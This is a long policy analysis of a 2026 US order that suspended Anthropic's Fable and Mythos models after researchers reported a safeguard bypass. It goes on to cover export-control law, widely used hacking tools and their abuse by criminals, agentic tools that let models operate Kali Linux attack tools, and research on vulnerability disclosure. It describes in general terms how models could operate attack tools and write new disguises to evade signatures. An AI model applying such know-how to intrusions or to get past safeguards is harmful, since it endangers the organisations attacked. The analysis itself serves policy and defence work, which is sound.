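Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer and, like its predecessor, was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

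Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of Friday 12 June. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic did not comply, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

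According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

David Sacks, the administration's former chief AI adviser, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that officials had warned Anthropic about the flaw, that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". He also said that the flaw gave users a working cyber weapon.

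The tests in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) are evidence against that description, at least for what the Amazon report contained. Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating an exploit, and every other model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all, could do the same. If these results are right, the marginal risk of the reported behaviour was close to zero, because anyone could already download a model that did it.

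Anthropic had an obvious stake in this result, and officials may have worried more about what someone else might obtain next than about what the researchers had obtained. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and that Fable differs from it only in its safeguards. Anthropic replies that the reported technique exposed none of this superior ability. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

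This seems inconsistent with testimony that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave to a House committee in July. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The letter to Anthropic had contained no details of the concern.

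On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

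The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security, but no earlier letter had covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

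The letter's legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a short list of countries such as Russia and China, but did not say what military-intelligence use Fable or Mythos enabled. The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as sending the technology to China. But the rule applies only when technology is released, and someone who types a question into Fable sees only an answer, not the weights. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security itself said that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

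The department's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review disputes this reply by comparing models to compiled code. The regulations expressly say that giving a foreigner compiled code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can recover source code from it, slowly and imperfectly.

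Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government, suggesting that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But to justify blocking every answer on these grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing, which was the fact in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because its members doubted that existing law covered it.

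The table shows how the law, on these readings, treats three ways of accessing a model, and whether an order to the developer could still end that access.

| How a foreigner reaches the model | Does export law cover it? | Can an order to the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the developer and handles unpublished weights | Probably | Yes |
| Sends questions to a hosted model | Disputed | Yes, within hours |
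| Downloads published weights | Generally not, because published technology is exempt | Only future downloads from the developer; existing copies remain |

Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

### Cutting access and recalling copies

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a stock of chips with serial numbers. The June order is a partial counterexample. It ended the use of two frontier models in under five hours without seizing any hardware, because every question to either model had to pass through a service that Anthropic controlled.

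It failed completely to separate foreigners from Americans. Netscape had the same problem with its browser in the 1990s. Providers could solve this by verifying every user's nationality, but they would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people.

A shutdown as fast as the one in June would have done little if the model's weights had been public. Had Anthropic posted Fable's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before a letter arrived on 12 June, and the company could have deleted only its own copy. The episode supports critics of open release, who had already argued that hosting a model leaves room to correct a mistake. It also supports advocates of open release, because a government can cut off a hospital's access to a hosted model overnight without explaining why, but cannot do so if the hospital has its own copy.

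### Did the order hurt defenders more than attackers?

Two days after the shutdown, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 42 signatures when iTnews published *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* and 126 when SC Media reported on it later. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the founder of Google's OSS-Fuzz. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order amounted to unilateral disarmament. Though divided on whether AI needs regulation at all, they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

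Unlike most of them, Moussouris had seen the research report, which Anthropic had shown her in confidence. She thought it described the ordinary work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. She believed that removing the model's ability to do this work would make it worse at defence, and that the order would not impede attackers, who had other models.

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that the open letter contradicted itself. He argued that defenders lost little when Fable and Mythos became unavailable if other models can do nearly everything those two can, and that if defenders could not do without them, attackers would presumably have valued them too. He added that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down dangers they had earlier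 advertised.

The claim is easiest to defend for Mythos. Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive work, so unless someone had stolen access, the order took it away only from defenders. But the loss was small. The partner programme had about 200 members, Anthropic's earlier models remained available, and the first organisations regained access to Mythos after two weeks.

Fable is harder to judge. Both attackers and defenders could use GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7 instead. Anthropic had also set Fable's filters to block requests that might be either defensive or offensive, such as looking for vulnerabilities, and some that were probably harmless. This deliberately made Fable a poor tool for much of the work the signatories wanted to protect, though programmers could still use it to write and repair code.

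Nobody has measured the shutdown's effects. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic gave a figure for flaws that went unfixed or were repaired late during those weeks. The government did not identify an attack that the order prevented, and Anthropic said that it knew of no reported bypass that had led to harm. The professionals' judgement deserves some weight because they use the tools daily, but they were predicting a harm, and the shutdown ended too soon to show much about whether they were right.

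Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the reported behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The first prediction looks too strong, because Anthropic did block the technique almost entirely. She was at least partly right about the second, because even with the shutdown over, the new filter stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more.

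Stout, one of several critics of the order who drew a wider conclusion, wanted Washington to abandon export controls that miss their aim and preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools could spread. A middle course, modeled on the Wassenaar exemptions, would keep a control but exempt the exchanges that defenders need. This would be harder to do with AI models, because a model's provider often sees only a few lines of code from a stranger, whereas a manufacturer that receives a bug report can be identified, as can its purpose.

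### From one letter to a licensing system

An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to news reports, the administration approved a broad launch in July.

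The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but Kessler nearly confirmed the point. Asked what would make the next company cooperate, he told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He also said that other departments, which review licence applications, do not necessarily review "is informed" letters. The State Department used to have similar discretion over encryption.

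Anthropic said in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair process, and complained that the letter met none of those standards. It has also proposed a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. Its first criterion is how far a technique takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already provide. The Amazon report would have scored low on that criterion, which would have given officials a published reason to wait.

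The government finished its framework in August and kept it secret. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress asks which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

The first of those questions matters a good deal to an American company that wants to publish weights. A separate essay in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A review before release is one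 such chokepoint, and it is the last point at which the weights themselves can be controlled.

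## Attack tools published for security testers

The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software did not cover some of the most widely used hacking tools, because anyone could already download them. Security testers wrote these tools for one another. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their networks and explain how they did it. Testers who imitate a real attacker over weeks or months call themselves a red team. Criminals and government hackers now use the same tools, including Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike. These tools are a closer precedent for a capable open-weight model than compilers or encryption, because they carry out parts of an attack.

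### Three tools and how people get them

Metasploit is an exploit framework that the American security researcher HD Moore started in 2003. It contains many ready-made exploits, called modules. A user picks a module, enters a target's address and runs the exploit without having to know how it works. In Mellinger's podcast episode *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?* (2021), the security researcher Jerry Gamblin called Metasploit "the easy button for hacking". Rapid7 owns Metasploit and sells an expanded version, but the core is free and its open source licence lets anyone copy, change or resell it.

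Mimikatz steals passwords from Windows computers. Windows used to keep the passwords of logged-in users in memory, in a form that a program with administrator rights could recover. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy published Mimikatz in 2011, after Microsoft downplayed the problem, and later released the source code. An intruder who controls one office computer can use Mimikatz to take the password of an administrator who has logged in there, and use it to log in to other computers.

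Cobalt Strike manages an intrusion once the attacker is inside. It places a small program called a beacon on the victim's computer, and the beacon regularly contacts a control server to collect commands and send back what it has found. Raphael Mudge, an American programmer, released Cobalt Strike in 2012, and the company now called Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra screens buyers and charges thousands of dollars a year for a licence. Criminals mostly use "cracked" copies with the licence check disabled.

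### Why testers want what attackers have

A hospital may own software that is supposed to raise an alarm when an intruder steals a password. The hospital can pay a tester to steal one, to find out whether the alarm works and whether anyone responds to it at night. A good result means little if the tester uses a method that no criminal would use.

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes the wider dispute over publishing these tools. Supporters say it teaches defenders about attacks, keeps testers' tools up to date and attracts newcomers to a profession short of trained people. Opponents say it gives attackers free tools that they would otherwise have to spend money developing. Litvak, then a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, thought there was very little evidence for either view.

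The argument that testers need these methods to imitate real attacks is partly circular, because criminals use many of them only because testers published them. But if a tester stopped using Mimikatz today, everyone else could still use it.

### Litvak's map of 129 tools

Litvak tried to find out how much attackers relied on published tools. He compiled open source attack tools with many different settings, because the same source code can produce different machine code, and extracted each tool's patterns. He then searched a database of millions of malware samples for these patterns. A match meant that a malware author had probably reused the tool's code, even if no security company had noticed. For tools written as scripts, he relied on published reports of attacks.

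Attackers at every level used open source hacking tools, according to ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) and The Daily Swig (2020). They ranged from the criminal operation TrickBot to DarkHotel, a group that works for a government. The most popular tools hid code inside another program's memory or gave an attacker remote control of a computer. Mimikatz dominated the category for moving from one computer to the next. ZDNet puts the number of tools at 129, while The Daily Swig describes 80 projects checked for reused code and 29 script-based tools, a total of 109.

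The least skilled attackers copied code without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. Many cybercriminals understood the tools well enough to customise them, and the most sophisticated groups built them into their own software. Turla, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, had been starting intrusions with Metasploit for two years. If an attempt failed, investigators found only a widely used tool, and Turla's own software stayed secret.

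Attackers mostly ignored published tools for collecting saved passwords and similar data, because criminal forums offered better ones. They also rarely used tools that required deep understanding to operate, even clearly powerful ones. Litvak therefore advised researchers to make their tools harder to use, or at least to put odd values in them that defenders could search for. For example, Mimikatz can forge the tickets that prove a user has logged in to a Windows network, and its forgeries last ten years by default instead of the usual ten hours.

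Litvak's study is good evidence that attackers save effort by using published tools, but it cannot show how many attacks would have failed without them. Turla could certainly have written its own software, but attackers who copied code they didn't understand probably could not have, so publication must have helped them most. The finding about complexity is only an association, since attackers may have ignored some complex tools because they had no use for them.

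### Metasploit modules and exploitation

Attackers never use most published software flaws. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Sensors on real networks recorded attempts to exploit 3.7 per cent of them within a year. The share was 16.5 per cent for flaws with a published proof of concept, and 37.1 per cent for the 283 flaws with a ready-to-run exploit in Metasploit or one of two commercial frameworks.

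Some of this difference arises because framework authors prefer popular targets, such as Microsoft's products, which attackers prefer too. Jacobs and colleagues allowed for this with a regression, a statistical method that compares flaws while holding other known factors constant. A ready-to-run exploit had a coefficient of 2.00, which means that the odds of exploitation were e², or about 7.4, times as high as for an otherwise similar flaw. For a flaw with the average 3.7 per cent chance of exploitation, the calculation is:

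odds without a ready exploit = 0.037 ÷ 0.963 ≈ 0.038

odds with one = 0.038 × 7.4 ≈ 0.28

probability with one = 0.28 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 22 per cent

The association is therefore weaker among similar flaws, but still strong.

A later study, *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020), found a higher figure for Metasploit alone. It examined about 76,000 flaws from 2009 to 2018 and did not limit the count to the first year. Attackers had exploited 63.2 per cent of the 1,208 flaws that had a Metasploit module, compared with 5.5 per cent of all flaws in the study.

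Jacobs and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether modules cause attacks. Metasploit's contributors may be good at predicting which flaws attackers will want, or may write modules for flaws already under attack. The sensors could also exaggerate the difference, because they detect only attacks for which somebody has written a signature (a description of what to look for), and a public exploit makes a signature easier to write. The sensors also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers and testers, although Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, doubted that harmless activity made up much of the total.

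Only 18.2 per cent of the exploited flaws in the 2020 figures had a Metasploit module, and about half had no published exploit code at all, so attackers evidently had other sources for most of what they used. But these studies don't measure how many victims each flaw had, and a single reliable module can be used in thousands of intrusions.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

In 2021 an employee of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. According to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, the intruders used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike and spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital before they demanded a ransom. By then they had taken over more than 80 per cent of the IT system. The HSE, which had more than 100,000 staff, had to go offline, and this put thousands of patients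 at risk.

A review by the accounting firm PwC found that the HSE's antivirus software had detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on the first infected computer on 31 March, six weeks before the ransomware ran. The software was set to record threats but not block them, and nobody acted on the warning. It might not have detected a tool written specially for this attack.

How much Cobalt Strike added to the attack is uncertain. Researchers link the ransomware, Conti, to a gang known as Wizard Spider. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), a catalogue of tools that hacking groups have obtained, records that Wizard Spider also used Metasploit and a free framework called Empire. The gang could probably have attacked the HSE without Cobalt Strike, perhaps more slowly or with more mistakes. The attack would have been much harder without any of the testers' tools. Mimikatz alone has been used by more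 than 25 groups, according to MITRE.

### What defenders have gained

Publishing Mimikatz pressured Microsoft to fix the weakness the tool exploited. From 2013, new versions of Windows stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default, and Windows 10 added a way to isolate login secrets from the rest of the system. Microsoft might have made these changes anyway, but it had known about the weakness before Mimikatz came out and hadn't fixed it. Mimikatz remained useful to attackers for years on computers that were older or carelessly configured.

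Published tools also help defenders recognise malware. Intezer's *Turning open source against malware* (2020) explains how to build a signature from an attack tool's code and search for that code in other files. This works well because very few legitimate programs do what these tools do. Malware authors often strip out readable text, but changing the machine code takes more work. According to The Daily Swig, Intezer staff used a signature for one popular library in June 2020 to find tools of the North Korean group Lazarus that hardly any antivirus product had detected.

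Metasploit can also help an organisation decide which flaws to fix first. Jacobs and colleagues tested simple rules for this, such as fixing the flaws that have a Metasploit module, against attacks recorded in December 2022. Attackers exploited 60.5 per cent of the flaws with a module that month, compared with 53.2 per cent of those on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. Flaws with a module also made up 14.9 per cent of all the flaws exploited that month, against 5.9 per cent for those on the government list. This is a measured benefit, but if modules cause some of the attacks, the rule partly predicts a danger that Metasploit created.

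The main reason for publishing these tools is the benefit of testing, which is poorly measured. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools* calls simulated attacks "a crucial component" of defence, and many security professionals would agree. But Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was missing, and he doubted that full-featured frameworks did much good. A convincing study would compare break-ins at similar organisations that do and don't test regularly. This is difficult because organisations that pay for tests tend to be richer and more careful already, and many victims don't disclose break-ins.

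The lack of data does not mean that the benefit is small. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike leave evidence that investigators can count, but nobody records the break-ins that failed because a tester had already found the weakness.

### The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike

Microsoft, Fortra and the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which health organisations exchange security warnings, went to court over the problem in 2023. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, a federal court in New York issued an order that March allowing them to act against the control servers. They could notify internet providers and national emergency response teams, which then helped take the servers offline. A beacon that cannot reach its server receives no more instructions, even if it is still on the victim's computer.

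Police joined the effort on a larger scale in July 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus, the end of a three-year investigation. The agency reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, who took down 593 of them. In March 2025 The Record reported Fortra's claim that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Fortra also said that the partners had seized more than 200 domains, and that servers were now taken down, on average, less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide.

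Fortra did not explain how it calculated the 80 per cent figure and had a commercial interest in showing progress. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), both from companies that track attackers' servers, provide a partial check.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies in use | 2023 to early 2025 | Down 80% |
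| Bridewell | Cobalt Strike servers | 2024 to 2025 | Down at least 34% |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike servers | 2024 to 2025 | "Slight decline" |

These figures may be compatible, because they cover different periods and the trackers' totals include servers run by licensed testers, which the campaign did not target. If lawful use held steady, the number of servers would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of cracked copies. But Bridewell is inconsistent, since another passage gives more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike addresses for 2025, about the same as the year before. The campaign probably reduced criminal use, but possibly by much less than 80 per cent.

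Enforcement was also weakest where Cobalt Strike servers were most common. Bridewell found that 42 per cent of the servers were in China, nearly all of them hosted by Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei. An American court order has little force there, and Fortra did not list China among the countries it credited with supporting Operation Morpheus.

### Whether criminals moved to substitutes

Some did. Bridewell reports that Sliver, a free open source framework, rose from about 15 per cent of attack-tool servers in 2024 to 23.2 per cent in 2025. This looks like a large shift, but the total fell from more than 15,000 servers to 10,272, so the number running Sliver hardly changed:

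2024: 15% of 15,000 ≈ 2,250

2025: 23.2% of 10,272 ≈ 2,380

On these figures, Sliver replaced very few of the missing Cobalt Strike servers. Recorded Future saw another framework, RedGuard, take Sliver's fifth place among attack tools. Both companies keep changing which tools they look for, so neither can trace a criminal's move from one tool to another.

The newer framework AdaptixC2 is a clearer case of substitution, though a small one. Anyone can download it free from the code-sharing site GitHub. The Record (2025) reports that researchers first saw criminals using it in August 2025, to deliver malware strongly associated with Russian ransomware gangs. Bridewell counted 90 to 94 AdaptixC2 servers a month from October to December, more than for either of two better-established rivals.

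Police action against other criminal software has also often had only a temporary effect, according to Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025). None of these sources measured whether the Cobalt Strike campaign reduced the number of successful break-ins.

Selling tools only to approved customers did not stop criminals from getting them either. The makers of Shellter, which helps testers get programs past antivirus software, vet every buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* (2025) reports that criminals were using it by late April 2025 to spread software that steals passwords. Brute Ratel, another commercial framework, leaked onto criminal forums. Cobalt Strike was the only paid tool among the three best known, yet Recorded Future found it on more than half of all attack-tool servers in 2025,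 compared with just over 10 per cent for Metasploit.

This suggests that restricting access is not enough, but the restrictions gave Fortra and Microsoft grounds to sue. Their case rested partly on copyright, which cracked copies infringe. Nobody needs to crack Sliver or AdaptixC2, so a court would need evidence that a particular server was attacking someone.

### Recognising a model at work

Like these tools, open-weight models appeal to both testers and criminals. Anyone can copy them, and people strip out their safeguards much as they crack a licence check. But the campaign against Cobalt Strike would be hard to repeat with a model, because a developer who releases weights usually gives everyone permission to run them. A criminal's copy therefore infringes nothing unless the licence forbids that use.

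A private copy of a model is also harder to find than a Cobalt Strike server, which has to communicate with the victim's computers and which investigators can look for by scanning the internet for its distinctive responses. A model doesn't need direct contact with the victim. A gang can run it on its own machines and send the model's commands through an ordinary server, so the gang still has the model if the police seize that server. A gang that rents computers to run a very large model is more exposed, but the rental company may be unable to tell an attacker from a tester.

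Models could also make attack code less recognisable. Cobalt Strike already lets its users disguise a beacon's traffic, for example as requests for jQuery, code that millions of websites load. But most attackers do not design their own disguises. About half of the disguised servers that Recorded Future found in 2025 used the jQuery one, so defenders know what to look for. A model could write a new disguise and a new version of the password stealer for every victim, which would defeat signatures based on familiar code.

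It would not defeat every kind of detection. Any program that takes passwords from Windows memory has to read the memory where Windows keeps them, and security software can watch for that no matter who wrote the program. The intruder also has to move between computers and send stolen files out. In both of the AI-assisted intrusions in MITRE's catalogue, one of them against Mexico's government, the attackers still used public tools that defenders already knew.

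### Models that operate the old tools

Litvak found that attackers avoided some powerful tools because they were hard to use. A model that can read a tool's manual, run the tool and correct its own mistakes removes much of that difficulty, and since 2025 developers have released software that makes it easy to use models this way. Villager, which the Chinese developer Cyberspike published in July 2025, connects DeepSeek's models to the tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses the tools and changes its plan as results come in. The security company Straiker counted about 10,000 downloads in the first two months.

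HexStrike AI, released free the same summer, lets models such as Claude and GPT operate more than 150 security tools. The security company Check Point soon found people on criminal forums claiming to have used it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment. These claims are weak evidence, since people on such forums often boast. But even if they are false, the tool's design undermines Litvak's advice to make tools complicated, because the model handles the complexity for the user.

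Releasing a capable model adds some marginal risk because it lets more people use every attack tool already on the internet, including tools that attackers had ignored. A test that measures only the exploits a model can write by itself would miss this risk. A fairer test would give the model Metasploit, Mimikatz and the rest of Kali Linux, since any real attacker could have them.

The trackers had seen only modest effects from AI by the end of 2025. Bridewell said AI was speeding up attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them, and Recorded Future had not yet seen widespread use of AI in the servers behind attacks. The models available then were much weaker than those of late 2026.

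Defenders can download Villager and HexStrike too. A small hospital that could never afford a red team might run one of these tools every week to get a list of its vulnerabilities. It would still need someone to fix them. The HSE had six weeks' warning and still did not prevent the attack on its systems.

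## Publishing software vulnerabilities

A small hospital that knows about vulnerabilities in its software usually can't fix them itself. It has to wait for each program's maker to publish a patch, then install it. Anyone who finds a new flaw therefore has to choose whom to tell first. Announcing it publicly warns the hospital but also alerts attackers. Security researchers have argued about this choice for more than thirty years.

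### From Bugtraq to the 90-day deadline

In 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disabled much of the early internet. The US Defense Department then funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to handle such emergencies. People who found flaws reported them to this centre, now called CERT/CC. It passed them to the software's maker and normally published nothing until a patch existed. Many researchers grew frustrated because some makers took years over a patch or never wrote one, while their customers didn't know they were exposed.

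Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, let researchers publish software flaws without going through CERT/CC. Subscribers posted full details, sometimes with exploit code and sometimes before a patch existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, thought companies fixed their software only when someone embarrassed them. They also argued that attackers often knew about a flaw already, and that an administrator who knew about it could at least switch off the affected program until a patch came.

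In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the publication of instructions for exploiting software flaws as "information anarchy". He argued that administrators could install a patch without knowing how to exploit the flaw, and that published instructions had helped people write recent worms. One of them, Code Red, infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Microsoft had released the patch a month earlier, on the day the discoverers announced the flaw. The announcement may have helped the worm's author, but the worm spread because hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked the patch.

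Most of the profession settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software's maker first and publishes once a patch is released or a deadline passes. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before the patch was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google was putting customers at risk for the sake of a rule. The next month Project Zero began allowing up to 14 extra days when a patch was nearly ready.

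Disclosure deadlines work as a threat, so they lose their force if researchers often make exceptions. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records five exceptions in 12 years. By 2020 the team was reporting that software makers met the 90-day deadline for 97.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities it disclosed to them. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it.

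### Whether publication speeds up patches

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, economists at Carnegie Mellon, tested the main argument for full disclosure. They combined CERT/CC's records with a database from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and compared the date each flaw became public with the date the software's maker patched it. Disclosure raised the chance that a maker would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Makers also patched flaws faster when they were severe or when CERT/CC had disclosed them.

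The study was observational, and some flaws may have become public because a patch was already close. But the result makes sense, since Telang and another colleague found that software companies lost market value when someone disclosed a flaw in their products.

A credible deadline also puts pressure on the maker, so the finding doesn't favour full disclosure over a deadline. In 2004, Arora, Telang and Xu analysed the trade-off in a theoretical model. They found that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best for society, and that a public body could do better by setting a waiting period short enough to hurry the maker.

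### Attacks before and after publication

Faster patches don't justify publishing a vulnerability if publication brings many more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied this question using records from 14 honeypots, computers that do no real work and exist only to attract attackers, so almost anything that reaches them is suspicious. They picked 328 flaws at random and counted the attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

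By the paper's simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. These figures seem to depend on a slip in arithmetic. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table enters this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publication shrinks to about 0.25 attacks a day, and the benefit of patching disappears:

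effect of publishing: (2.58 + 1.66 − 2.05 + 0.15 − 0.31 − 0.03 + 0.005 − 0.013) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.25

The numbers in brackets are the changes from one period to the next, minus the change for flaws that were still secret. They vary so much that a few unusual weeks determine the average.

The paper's regressions do not use that table, but their results conflict. In one, flaws with a patch attracted slightly more attacks than published flaws without one. In another, which accounts for the time since publication, patching a known flaw cut attacks by about 31 per computer per day. That estimate is hard to take literally because published flaws without a patch drew an average of 0.45 attacks.

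The same study's finding about patches has held up better. When a flaw and its patch were published together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches give attackers new information. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, see which lines the maker changed, and work out what was wrong with them. A patch therefore protects people who install it quickly but makes attacks more likely on those who don't.

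*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) later examined a much larger sample of 75,807 flaws and found that about 4.1 per cent had public exploit code within a year. Half of the exploits that appeared did so within two days, but a few very late ones raised the average to 91 days. Users who wait a month to install a patch therefore face no public exploit for the great majority of flaws, but for the few that are exploited, the code is often public before they patch.

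*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws they had disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks across more targets. According to Temple University's summary of the study, the total volume of attacks did not change, because attackers concentrated their activity in the early part of a flaw's life. This shift mainly harms those who patch slowly. The effect was also stronger in periods when researchers were reporting many flaws, which is a concern in 2026 because AI models are finding thousands of them.

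### When exploit code comes before the patch

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, a 2021 report by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, addressed the most disputed form of full disclosure, which is publishing working exploit code when no patch exists. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the study and supplied most of the data. The data covered 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and included scans of 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, shared its records of attacks.

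Supporters of publishing exploits early say that working code proves a flaw is real, gives organisations a reason to act, and helps security companies write detection signatures. The data gave little support to any of these claims. The first three rows below come from the study, and the last two from SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

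| | Exploit code before the patch | Patch before exploit code |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to repair, in the first year | 63 days | 53 days |
| Time to repair half of the affected machines | 112 days | 97 days |
| Start of attacks, measured from the patch | 98 days earlier on average | – |
| Machines repaired after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median wait for a detection signature | 27 days | 4 days |

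The difference in repair is small, but it is the opposite of what supporters of early exploits would expect. The difference in signatures is large. Cyentia suspected that software makers and security companies prepare signatures together during coordinated disclosure, and that a surprise exploit disrupts this work.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, which had less data, put the shift at 47 days rather than 98, and according to the newer study, the figure grows with the length of time examined. The timing of attacks is also measured from the patch's release, so if a maker is three months late with a patch, attacks will appear to come three months earlier, even if attackers worked at their usual speed. Some exploits may also have become public only because criminals were already using them. The 98-day figure is good evidence that users suffer when exploits come before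 patches, but weaker evidence that publishing the exploits was the cause.

Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others and affected six times as many organisations. Cyentia concluded that publishing exploit code perhaps helps attackers more than defenders, even after a patch. But, as with Metasploit's modules, exploit writers and attackers may favour the same easy flaws in popular products. When Cyentia compared only flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the ratio of attack activity rose to nearly 30. Differences in the general type of flaw therefore don't explain the gap, but the popularity of the affected products still might.

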